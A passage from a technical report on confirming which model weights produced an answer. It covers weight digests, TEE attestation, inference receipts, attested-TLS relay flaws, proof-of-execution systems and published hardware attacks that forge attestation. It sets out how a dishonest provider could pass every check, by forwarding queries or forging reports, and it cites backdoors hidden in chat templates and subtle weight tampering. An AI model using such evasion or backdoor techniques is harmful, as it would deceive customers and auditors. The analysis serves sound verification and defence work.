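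Users who follow NVIDIA's guide check a copy they downloaded themselves, and NIM separately compares the files it downloads with built-in checksums. An OMS manifest contains one hash per file, while an attestation like Tinfoil's uses a dm-verity root hash of a whole disk image, so the two can't be compared directly. Someone who holds the files has to compute both and publish that they correspond to the same weights.

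### Reference values for open and closed weights

If the weights are open, anyone can do the calculation, and one careful person who publishes the result can save everyone else the work. Mistakes and lies are easy to expose because others can repeat the calculation.

When weights are closed, only the developer can compute their digest. Imamura writes that a verifier can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running" inside the TEE. Tinfoil's method for private models likewise lets users check only that they get the same model every time. Customers can also compare digests, which makes it harder for a provider to serve a cheaper model to some of them. But if the provider served the cheaper model to everyone from the start, every receipt would still match the published digest.

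The digest is more informative if an independent auditor has the weights, computes h from the files, and signs a report on what they found. An auditor who tests the model only through the provider's ordinary service can report on its answers, but needs receipts from the test to link those answers to h. Imamura proposes measured audit software that would test the weights inside a TEE and sign the result together with the digest, so the developer would not have to hand over the weights. Without such an arrangement, outsiders can judge the model only by its answers. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to reverse-engineer the software on Apple's devices before they could run independent benchmarks on the model in Apple's cloud.

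Developers of closed models often send their weights to the server encrypted. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a service that releases the decryption key only after the server passes attestation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on a proposed standard for the same purpose. Its public demonstration so far runs on synthetic evidence. These schemes protect the developer from the hardware operator. A customer learns at most that the weights came from someone who held the encryption key and could have encrypted any model with it.

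### When two models count as the same

Whether two models are "the same" depends on why someone is asking. A regulator enforcing a ban on a particular model would want to count a compressed copy as the same model. Someone who wants to know whether a safety test still applies should be much stricter. A weight digest suits neither purpose perfectly, because the digest and the model's behaviour can each change without the other.

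Quantized copies show the first problem. Liu and Tsai quantized one file with the same settings on two types of processor and got different bytes in three of the four formats they tried, because one compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds differently. Copies made with and without the fused step were practically equal in quality, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 10.744 and 10.750. In another case, the differing bytes represented exactly the same numbers.

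Accepting any copy whose weights are close to the original's is unsafe. Liu and Tsai altered one row of a model's word table, in steps small enough to pass their statistical tests for tampering, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It is safer to treat the quantized copy as a separate model and record how it was made. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes converting the model inside a TEE, which then publishes an attestation linking the original to the copy.

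Even an honest conversion can change a model's behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that 8-bit copies of the Apertus models lose almost nothing, but that one 4-bit format produces invalid numbers when applied to the attention layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. *HindsightBench* (2026) ran one audit on the same Qwen weights at three precisions. One of its main measures held steady between the 8-bit and 4-bit versions but shifted at 16 bits, so a test result strictly applies only to the precision tested. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with quantized files in public registries that do not work at all, which a digest identifies as reliably as working ones.

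An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base files. The common LoRA method replaces a matrix W in the base model with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension is 16, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The digest of the base files is the same whether or not the adapter is loaded. An operator can also add BA to W and save the result, which has a completely different digest even though it computes the same thing as the base and adapter together, apart from rounding. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a measurement has to cover the base and the adapter and bind them together. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this by computing one digest for both at startup.

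The same design puts the system prompt into the attestation for each answer, since the weight digest doesn't cover it. The digest also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered units a model reads, or the chat template, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights. OMS signatures and whole-disk root hashes can cover these files.

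Some services offer several models under one name and use a router to choose between them, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper model. A digest for one of the models doesn't show which one answered. Tinfoil's router instead maps each name to one repository. This mapping is part of the router's program, which runs in its own TEE, so the router's measurement covers it. The router checks each model server before forwarding anything to it, and every response names the server that produced it. A router that chose by difficulty would need to publish the digests of all its candidate models and record its choice for every answer.

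Finally, identical weights can give different or worse answers because of the software around them. *DiFR* (2025) compared providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference run, using about 500,000 output tokens from each, and found that how far they diverged from it varied widely. Heavy quantization could explain a large divergence, but so could a different tokenizer or chat template, which need not be a fault. A weight digest would distinguish quantization from the other two explanations. To find a bug in the inference engine, a verifier would also need the software's measurement and a version known to work correctly.

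## Tying one output to one run of the model

A weight digest identifies the weights that a server loaded, but customers usually care about one particular answer. Suppose a hospital sends a hosted model a question x about a drug dose and gets back an answer y, with an inference receipt that contains the digest h. The hospital can conclude that the weights with digest h produced y only if the hardware is sound, the reference value is trustworthy, the signing key never left the attested environment, the receipt is fresh, its hashes match x and y, and the program really ran the model.

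The hospital can quickly check the hashes itself. With some work, it can also get evidence about the key and freshness. It is much harder to establish whether the program ran the model, and no receipt can do that alone.

### The Attested Inference Receipt

The Attested Inference Receipt (AIR), a draft format that Tsyrulnikov submitted to the IETF, is a useful test case because the draft describes the format's limits in detail. Version 02, from July 2026, is still an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

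One receipt covers one request and is typically smaller than a kilobyte. A single signature covers its 16 required fields and two optional ones. The signature shows only that whoever holds the key wrote these values, so it matters which ones a verifier can check against another source.

| Field | Content | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Labels that the operator chose | None |
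| Weight digest | Hash of the model's files | Compare with a published value |
| Request and response hashes | Hashes of the bytes that went in and out | Recompute from one's own copies |
| Hash of the attestation document | Pointer to the hardware's signed report | Get the report and hash it |
| Measurements | Copies of values in that report | Compare each value with the report |
| Time and sequence number | The program's clock and counter | None |
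| Nonce (optional) | A random value from the customer | Only the customer who chose it can compare |
| Security mode | "Production" or "evaluation" | None |

The program copies the measurements into the receipt and could write anything there, so they are not evidence until the verifier has compared them with the report. A dishonest program could likewise write "production" as its security mode, so Tsyrulnikov gives that value no weight. The field exists so that an honest test system can mark its receipts for rejection. The other optional field records how the program computed the digest, for example from a single file or from a list of per-file hashes. Without it, a verifier can compare h with a published value but can't recompute h from the files.

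### Binding the key to the hardware

The program generates a new key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key, or a hash that covers it, into a field of the hardware's report that software can fill. The hardware then signs the whole report, including that field. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, the field has room for the key itself. Intel TDX, which protects whole virtual machines like AMD's technology, offers only 64 bytes, so the program fills the field with a SHA-512 hash of several values, including the receipt key, the key for the encrypted connection and a nonce for the session. The verifier gets the same values separately, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the report.

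Tsyrulnikov describes an attack that can work if the verifier skips this comparison. An attacker who has broken into the program copies its private key, obtains a genuine hardware report from another machine, and signs receipts that point to that report. The signature and the report are both valid but unrelated. Checking that the report contains the receipt key exposes the mismatch. The check doesn't help if the attacker pairs the stolen key with the original report, which does contain the key, so security depends heavily on the key never leaving the TEE. Replacing keys often would limit how long a stolen one is useful.

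A verifier that wants to claim that the receipt came from a TEE has to do the following:

1. Get the hardware report whose hash is in the receipt and check its signatures up to the vendor's root key.
2. Check that the report contains the key that signed the receipt.
3. Compare the receipt's measurements with those in the report, and insist on the ones that identify the program.
4. Compare the measurements with reference values, and reject machines in debug mode or with outdated firmware.
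5. Check the nonce, or check that no earlier receipt had the same unique number.

The third step is easy to get wrong on Intel TDX, because the measurements AIR requires there describe the platform, while those that identify the application are optional. A receipt without the application measurements still has a valid format, so a careless verifier could accept one from a machine running any program. Tsyrulnikov calls a check of the format and signature alone "AIR-local" and requires verifiers to state which level of checking they did.

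The reference implementation from Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, does the full procedure only on Nitro. On Intel TDX, the receipt points to a report generated at start-up, while the evidence for the key is in a separate report. Under the draft's rules, such receipts count only as AIR-local. The only test on a machine with a confidential GPU was a TDX test on Google's cloud, so the implementation does not yet reach the higher level on the kind of machine that would serve a large language model.

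### Freshness

Hashes of x and y do not prevent replay when the same exchange can happen twice. Suppose a bank asks a model every morning whether a list of payments looks suspicious, and the answer is nearly always "no". If the list hasn't changed, Tuesday's request and answer have the same hashes as Monday's, and a provider could send Monday's receipt again without running the model. The bank can prevent this by choosing a new nonce on Tuesday. It can also keep the unique numbers of all earlier receipts and reject duplicates or, less securely, accept only receipts with a recent timestamp.

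Only the party that chose a nonce can use it to confirm that a receipt is fresh. An auditor who reads the bank's receipts a year later can't tell whether the bank chose the nonce at the time of the run or made it up afterwards. The receipt's timestamp doesn't settle this, because it comes from the server's own clock, and on Nitro the enclave takes its clock from the host machine. Tsyrulnikov concludes that later audits need something outside the receipt, such as a public log that adds an independent timestamp.

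Even a receipt with a fresh nonce usually points to an older hardware report, because programs typically request the report when they start and then refer to it in every receipt until they restart. If an attacker took over the program after it requested the report, its receipts would still pass every check.

### Attested connections that end at another machine

Many services issue no receipts and attest the connection instead. Tinfoil's customers, for example, check that the key securing their encrypted connection matches the one in the hardware's report, and then treat everything that arrives over that connection as coming from the attested software. Engineers call this approach attested TLS, after Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. In 2026 researchers disclosed serious weaknesses in it publicly, the first of which they had reported to a vendor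 in October 2025.

In ordinary TLS, a certificate shows whose server the customer has reached. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's protocol for attested TLS and a draft IETF standard, both of which replace the certificate with evidence about the software. The customer then learns what the server is running but not whose it is. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and an attacker who has compromised one such machine can use it against every customer.

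If the other machine is sound, diversion doesn't change which weights answered, because the same measured software loads the same weights. Diversion may still matter a lot to a customer whose data must stay in one country. If the other machine is compromised, its attestation proves nothing about the answer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly treats diversion as a threat only when the connection goes to a machine that someone can physically attack. Its remedy is proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation.

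Relay attacks are worse, because the customer checks evidence from the right server while encrypting data for the attacker. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection during setup, using ProVerif, a program that searches formal models of protocols for attacks. All seven failed against an attacker who had learned the private key that the server's software generated for the connection, through a leak or a bad source of random numbers. This strong assumption probably explains why *TEE Anchor* describes binding the server's certificate as robust, while Sardar and colleagues found that binding the server's public key was not. Even so, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have published security advisories, and the best-known flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5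 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp among those affected.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection exists, when both sides share a secret that can go into the evidence. Privasys switched to this method in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes that the customer's software let the connection set-up begin but hold back all data until it has verified the server's evidence.

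Receipts limit the damage from a relay attack. The attacker could still read x and y, but would need the receipt key to change either one undetected, because a changed question would no longer match the request hash and a changed answer would no longer match the response hash. A receipt also gives the customer evidence to show other people, which an attested connection does not.

### A program that forwards the question

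The most difficult condition to prove is that the program ran the model. For example, a provider could write a server program that loads the weights with digest h and computes the digest correctly, but never uses the weights to answer questions. Instead, it forwards each question x to a cheaper model at another company, receives the answer y, and signs a receipt with h and the correct hashes of x and y. The program runs in a genuine TEE, generates its key there, and includes the customer's nonce. Every signature is valid, and the measurement also matches if the customer got the reference value from the provider.

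Each field in this receipt is accurate. Weights with digest h were in memory, x came in and y went out, but these facts do not show that the weights turned x into y, as Tsyrulnikov states explicitly. The digest alone does not show that the program loaded or ran the files, and the two hashes do not show that the response is the model's output for that request. The program may also hash x and y in a different form from the one the model processed, for instance before splitting the text into tokens. The receipt also does not record the sampling settings, which affect how random the answers are.

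Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, another IETF draft. They promise cryptographic proof that a specific model produced a specific output, and accept a signed hardware report as one form of it. That claim is too strong for a hardware report, because the hardware signs only a measurement of the software and some bytes that the software supplied, and the rest of the proof depends on what the software does. The claim does fit the draft's other form of evidence, a zero-knowledge proof of the computation itself, but the draft puts the current limit of such proofs at about 100 million parameters.

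To rule out forwarding, somebody has to read the program's source code, and others must be able to rebuild it and get the same measurement. A ban on outgoing connections in the measured configuration helps, because the program can then forward questions only by exploiting a flaw. The ban loses its value if the program reads the address of its "model server" from an unmeasured settings file. Forwarding can also be legitimate. For example, Tinfoil's router forwards every request but first checks the receiving server's attestation.

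Ordinary GPU servers come close to this thought experiment. The serving program runs on the main processor and hands most of the computation to a GPU, but AIR receipts cover only the main processor. Someone who holds only the receipt has to treat the GPU as an outside computer in an unknown state. Tsyrulnikov therefore prohibits presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. A verifier has to get the GPU's own report separately, or rely on measured software that will not start without it.

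### From a start-up snapshot to proof of execution

A customer who trusts the program may still worry that somebody tampered with it while it was running. The start-up measurement would not change if an attacker exploited a bug in a machine-learning library, altered the weights in memory after the program had hashed them, or made a router pick a smaller model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) addresses part of this problem with a system called EVOLVE.

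EVOLVE provides a proof of execution, which is evidence that a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Researchers had mostly built such proofs for microcontrollers, using hardware features that servers lack. EVOLVE uses software to produce them on ordinary Intel TDX machines.

1. Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program. Nearly all writes to memory, and all function calls whose destination the program chooses while running, now go through a small piece of code called the monitor.
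2. At start-up, the evidence includes measurements of the monitor and the rewritten program.
3. A request names an operation, which in practice means one model. The monitor stores the input and authorises only that operation to write the output. Library code that several models share counts as part of the authorised operation until it finishes.
4. While the model runs, the monitor blocks any attempt to change the stored input or the monitor's own records, and any write to the output by other code.
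5. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into a new hardware report.

The four flags record that the operation started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred, and that no forbidden call occurred. The verifier accepts the output only if all four equal 1. Each answer gets its own report, so the evidence dates from the run itself. Producing the report took about 0.02 milliseconds.

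Chantasantitam and colleagues tested decision trees and small neural networks on five standard data sets. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The results ranged from no measurable slowdown for the largest tree to 3.73 times as long for one of the networks. The slowdown comes from the monitor, which adds about half a microsecond to every write it checks, so programs that compute a lot between writes slow down least. At that rate, a language model that made two million checked writes for each word would need an extra second per word.

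The largest model tested took up 29 megabytes, thousands of times less than a large language model. EVOLVE also can't monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory. It runs programs directly on the machine's firmware, while NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

EVOLVE has gaps even for small models. The formal proofs cover the functions that decide whether to allow an access, but not the whole monitor. The monitor doesn't check for writes to the model's own weights, so if a bug corrupted them in memory, all four flags could stay at 1 unless the weights were on read-only pages. EVOLVE also wouldn't expose the provider in the thought experiment. If the authorised operation forwards the question, it still wrote the output, and the evidence is valid. EVOLVE helps an honest provider show that nobody hijacked its software,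 but somebody still has to read the code to find out what the software does.

Run-time evidence for GPUs is at an earlier stage. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, note in *WarpGuard* that existing GPU attestation checks code only when it loads. They cite an attack that overflows a GPU buffer to redirect a program that passed this check. The CPU can also launch the wrong GPU program, even when every program on the machine is genuine. Their WarpGuard prototype traces which code runs on the GPU and which CPU call launched it. On eight image-processing models on a small embedded computer, it cut throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it traced whole functions, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 at the finest level of detail. WarpGuard also requires trusting the operating system and the GPU drivers, which customers use TEEs partly to avoid.

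### Receipts signed without hardware

A provider can also sign answers with an ordinary company key. *AEX* (Guan, March 2026) proposes an extension that adds a signed object to the responses of existing AI services and leaves them otherwise unchanged. The signature ties the customer's request to the output. Guan says it does not prove which weights or hardware the provider used, or that there was no hidden prompt.

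A developer's signature on its model's responses is most useful against middlemen. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to resell well-known models, with 187 research papers relying on them. The usefulness of their answers differed from the official service's by up to 47%. If the developer signed its responses, a reseller could not pass off another model's answers as the developer's to customers who checked the signature. The hospital's receipt from a TEE would be stronger evidence about the weights, but only if the hospital had appraised the serving software. A company signature needs less work, but the customer learns only what the company is willing to vouch for.

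AEX also handles two practical matters that a single response hash leaves open. Services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX hashes each piece together with its position i, which gives H(i), and then links the pieces into a chain:

chain(i) = SHA-256(chain(i−1), H(i))

The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the provider signs the last value. If someone drops, alters or reorders a piece, the last value changes. AEX also lets a trusted intermediary, such as a company gateway that removes patients' names, sign a record of each change, so the customer can tell an announced edit from a secret one.

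The two approaches can be combined by keeping the signing key inside a TEE. The customer then knows which measured software signed, and also gets AEX's handling of streams and edits.

### Copied answers and content labels

Suppose a doctor at the hospital pastes the answer into an email to a colleague and leaves out the receipt. The colleague then has text that any model or person could have written, and nothing links it to h. Attaching the receipt may not be enough. If the program hashed the whole response, including formatting and identifiers, the pasted paragraph will have a different hash. The hash will also differ if the email program changed a single quotation mark. The doctor has to forward the original response with the receipt, and the colleague still can't tell whether the response is fresh, because the doctor chose the nonce.

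A receipt can also mislead someone who sees only the answer. Anyone can write a paragraph, ask the model to repeat it word for word, and get a genuine receipt for it. That person would have to read the request to notice.

Content labels are meant for material that circulates in this way. C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to a picture, video or other file, which can include that an AI tool made it. According to Guan, C2PA differs from AEX because it follows a media file through its life and does not record an exchange between a customer and a model.

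EU law now requires providers of generative AI to mark its output. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied to AI providers and the organisations that use their systems since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the EU market before that date had a grace period, which ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (iMagazine, 2026) confirms that the duty covers text as well as images, audio and video.

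For text, one method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. Unlike a receipt, a watermark can survive the doctor's copying and pasting. But a provider can put the same watermark on the output of every model it runs, so the colleague would learn only that an AI probably wrote the text and perhaps whose AI it was. The mark wouldn't help a regulator who wants to know whether the provider served the audited weights or a cheaper substitute, because text from both would carry it.

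### Missing receipts

Text can lack a receipt because a person wrote it, because the provider doesn't issue receipts, or because somebody lost or removed the receipt. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that the model with digest h wrote an anonymous document. If only 2% of the model's texts circulate with their receipts, the missing receipt lowers the probability to 0.3 × 0.98 / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7), or 29.6%. A missing label is similarly weak evidence that a person wrote something. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) describes four ways in which publishers may avoid labelling AI content, so even a law-abiding publication can contain unlabelled AI text.

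A missing receipt is more informative when the customer deals directly with a service that has promised one. Suppose the hospital's provider attaches receipts to 99.9% of genuine answers, and the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that any given answer comes from a substituted model. If half of the substituted answers lack receipts, the probability that an answer without a receipt came from a substituted model is 0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 83%. If the provider attached receipts to only 95% of genuine answers, the probability would drop to 9%. Even at 83%, the hospital would have to investigate to tell a substitution from an unusual fault.

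Customers can make such cases simpler by refusing answers that lack receipts. In AEX, a customer can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

Auditing everything a model did is harder, because the provider may hand over only the receipts that look good. AIR receipts are numbered in sequence, so a gap suggests a missing receipt. But the numbering restarts whenever the program does, and a compromised program can give its receipts any numbers. A public log would show when the provider submitted each receipt, but not the ones it never submitted. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a rule to the log, for example that customers accept an answer only with proof that its receipt is already there. The provider could then hide a run only if a customer was willing to accept the answer without that proof.

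## Trust in the hardware and software that make the measurement

A receipt with a fresh nonce and a matching measurement is only as trustworthy as the hardware and software that took the measurement. On a typical inference server, the chip measures the kernel and a loader at launch, and the loader then hashes the weights to get the digest h. Engineers call this layered measurement, because each component measures the one above it. A corrupt loader can report h for any weights, and a corrupt kernel can feed false data to an intact loader. A hospital that relies on h therefore relies on every layer below it, down to a key inside the chip.

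### Why the order of measurement matters

Measurement can detect corruption but can't prevent it. An attacker can corrupt a component just after its measurement, or corrupt the measurer so that it reports a good result. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) shows that what an attacker has to do to escape detection depends on the order of the measurements.

Suppose a server has a checker that measures the loader, and the loader hashes the model's weights. A month ago, an attacker swapped the weights and altered the loader so that it always reports h, the hash of the original weights.

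Suppose the loader hashes the weights before the checker inspects the loader. An altered loader can report the expected hash h, and the attacker can then restore the original loader before the inspection, so both checks pass. The attacker had a month to prepare and needed to work quickly only when restoring the loader.

Now suppose the checker inspects the loader at 10:00:00 and the loader hashes the weights at 10:00:05. If the altered loader is still in place during the inspection, the checker finds it. If the attacker has already restored the original, the loader reports a digest that doesn't match the expected one. To avoid detection, the attacker must alter the loader again within those five seconds or have corrupted the checker too.

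Rowe's "recent or deep" theorem extends this to larger systems. For a component o, let D1(o) be the components that measure o, together with whatever those measurers need in order to run properly, such as the kernel. Let D2(o) be the same set worked out for every member of D1(o), which goes one layer deeper. A measurement of o is well supported if it comes after a measurement of every member of D1(o). Suppose o is corrupt, its measurement is well supported, and no measurement shows a problem. Then the attacker did at least one of two things:

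- corrupted a member of D1(o) after that member's own measurement (recent), or
- corrupted a member of D2(o) (deep).

The proof starts with a corrupt component o whose measurement looks good. Some member m of D1(o) must then have been corrupt when o was measured. An earlier measurement of m also looked good. If m was sound when it was measured, the attacker corrupted it afterwards. If m was already corrupt, then its measurer, or something the measurer needed, was corrupt too, and that component belongs to D2(o).

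The theorem assumes that no component depends on itself, even indirectly, and that a sound measurer running on sound components always detects corruption. Rowe acknowledges that the second assumption is optimistic, because a check that covers only part of a program's memory can miss a change elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the root of trust is uncorrupted, since measurements would be meaningless otherwise.

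Measurements show only the system's state at the time they are made, so those taken at launch don't rule out later corruption. A verifier can narrow this gap by requesting new measurements with a nonce and setting a deadline for the reply.

### What the verifier must know about the order

The verifier sees only signed evidence, so the evidence has to show the order of the measurements. Rowe studied this for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. When a component adds a value v to a register containing r, the chip replaces r with a hash of v and r together. The register's final contents therefore depend on the order of the additions. The chip signs these contents together with the verifier's nonce.

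If all the components share one register, a corrupt component in the top layer can add all the expected values itself, in the expected order, even though nobody took the measurements. Rowe's solution gives each component a register that no other component can write to. If the evidence then looks good, either the measurements ran from the bottom up or the attacker made a recent or deep corruption. TPMs at the time could distinguish only five groups of components, so Rowe assumed a virtual TPM that could distinguish more.

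An inference receipt contains h but doesn't show whether anything measured the loader before the loader computed h. The verifier has to learn this from the design of the start-up software. For Tinfoil, a verifier can do so by reading the published code.

### A layered system built and tested

Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe a working system that follows these principles. The team, which includes Rowe, comes from the University of Kansas, the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency. Its example is a computer that passes emails from a restricted network to an open one and filters them on the way. It runs ordinary Linux and works as follows:

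1. At start-up, each stage hashes the next and adds the result to the TPM. The TPM will use its signing key only if the registers match an approved start-up.
2. The kernel refuses to launch any of the system's programs whose hash is wrong, and a security policy limits which programs can touch which files.
3. When a verifier asks for evidence, a tool examines the running kernel for changes that an intruder would need to leave behind.
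4. Other tools then measure the security policy, the email programs and their settings, and the TPM signs the results with the verifier's nonce.

The system starts a new process for each email, so a malicious message can't corrupt the handling of the next one.

Thomas and colleagues tried to defeat their own design. When they altered each start-up component in turn, the signing key became unavailable. When they loaded a malicious module into the kernel, the next kernel check detected it. The system also detected every email program they swapped for a bad version. One attestation took 5.48 seconds, including 5.05 for the kernel check. Repeating it every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by 1.3%. They ran these tests on a desktop computer with a TPM emulated in software.

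They also used a program that searches for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would escape detection. It found attacks when the attacker could corrupt any component at any time. It found none once they assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the hardware or start-up firmware, couldn't change the security policies without first corrupting the kernel, couldn't corrupt a component during an attestation, and didn't tailor the attack to the measuring tools.

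They needed the assumption about tailored attacks because the tool that checks the kernel gets its data from that kernel, and the kernel checks the tool before launching it. They showed that a corrupted kernel can switch off its check on programs, and an attacker could then replace the tool with a dummy that always reports a sound kernel. The theorem doesn't apply when two components check each other in this way.

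A TEE doesn't remove these problems. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside a protected virtual machine is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else. One of their rules is that attestation shouldn't depend on secrets that a brief break-in could expose. Many receipt designs break this rule because they keep the signing key in the memory of the program that handles customers' prompts. Thomas and colleagues have sketched but not built a version for AMD's SEV-SNP that would keep keys in a separate, more privileged part of the virtual machine and give the kernel-checking tool a read-only view of the kernel.

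### Three attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the hardware is sound. Three attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with the right access can break this assumption on widely used servers. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM in September 2025. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the attack described in *TEE.fail* (2026). In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted a root secret from an AMD processor using only software. The affected products include SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

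| Attack | Products | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Brief access to the motherboard, with a device costing under €50 | Access to memory that the hardware should protect |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Access to the memory slots and control of the operating system, with equipment costing under $1,000 | On Intel, the key behind the machine's attestation reports; on AMD, signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine |
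| Milan extraction | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan, the first generation to support it | Full software control of the host, including its stored firmware | The secret from which the chip derives its report-signing keys |

Battering RAM undermines the assumption that protected memory still holds what the hardware measured. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device passes the trust checks at start-up and can turn malicious later, so a genuine measurement can be out of date. The attack gets past the fixes Intel and AMD issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team that SecurityWeek says needed only $10 of equipment. KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide access to the motherboard, and that the attack leaves no trace.

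TEE.fail does more damage on Intel machines, because the attacker can sign a report for any software, running anywhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still received Intel's highest trust rating. SGX and TDX reports rely on the same Intel-signed component, so an attacker can forge both with one stolen key. Chuang and colleagues also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, and ran the front end of a language model with no protection while it passed NVIDIA's check. The GPU's security was intact, but a processor report and a GPU report together no longer showed that both came from the same machine.

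On AMD machines, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from a widely used cryptography library running inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports. A receipt key is the same kind of secret as the recovered keys, so an operator might be able to forge receipts that point to a genuine AMD report.

The Milan attack defeats the check on firmware versions. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, and old firmware can't compute the keys of newer versions, so a customer can reject reports from firmware with known flaws. But someone who has the root secret can compute the key for every version and forge a report that appears to come from the newest firmware. A customer who does every check correctly will accept it.

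AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed in 2021. This answer is weak because an attacker who controls the host can put the old firmware back, and the separate keys for each firmware version were supposed to make that harmless. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors.

### What forged evidence does to a receipt

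A customer can read a program's source code to check whether it secretly forwards questions, but this doesn't help against a provider with a stolen Intel key. The provider can publish a harmless program, run a different one, and sign a report containing the harmless program's measurement and a receipt key of its own choosing. The signatures, key binding, measurement and nonce would all pass the customer's checks.

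A valid receipt is therefore weaker evidence if this particular operator could have forged it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its provider substitutes a cheaper model, and that an honest provider produces valid evidence 99% of the time. If only 1% of substituting providers can forge the evidence, a valid receipt lowers the hospital's estimate of the chance of substitution to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.891), or about 0.1%. If half of them can, the estimate falls only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.891), or about 5%.

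Receipts already on file may lose value too. Someone who steals a key today can create a report and receipts dated last March that look genuine. An independent timestamp from March rules out backdating, but it doesn't show that the key was still secret then. The processors shipped with the weakness, so even receipts from before the disclosures could have been forged. A provider confronted with an embarrassing receipt may also claim that someone else forged it.

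A stolen key identifies the chip it came from, so the chip maker or the verifier can reject that chip's reports once they know it was broken. But verifiers commonly accept any genuine chip with current firmware, in which case one broken machine can supply false evidence for a whole data centre.

### The dispute over the threat model

Both vendors say these physical attacks fall outside what their products are meant to stop. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It published this limit in 2021 and doesn't plan to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves this position unchanged. AMD plans no fixes (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon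 6 processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but it lists the same processors among those that TEE.fail affects.

The weakness came from a trade-off between security and performance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a move towards TEEs that run almost as fast as unprotected machines, even if they no longer resist physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's newer encryption raised the memory SGX can protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte but dropped guarantees that the older version had. A large language model wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes, so running one in a TEE depends on that trade-off. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel can't fix the encryption by updating existing processors.

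They reply to the vendors that many people use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as its attestation is valid. The attestation is supposed to guard against the machine's operator, who has unlimited, unsupervised access to the hardware.

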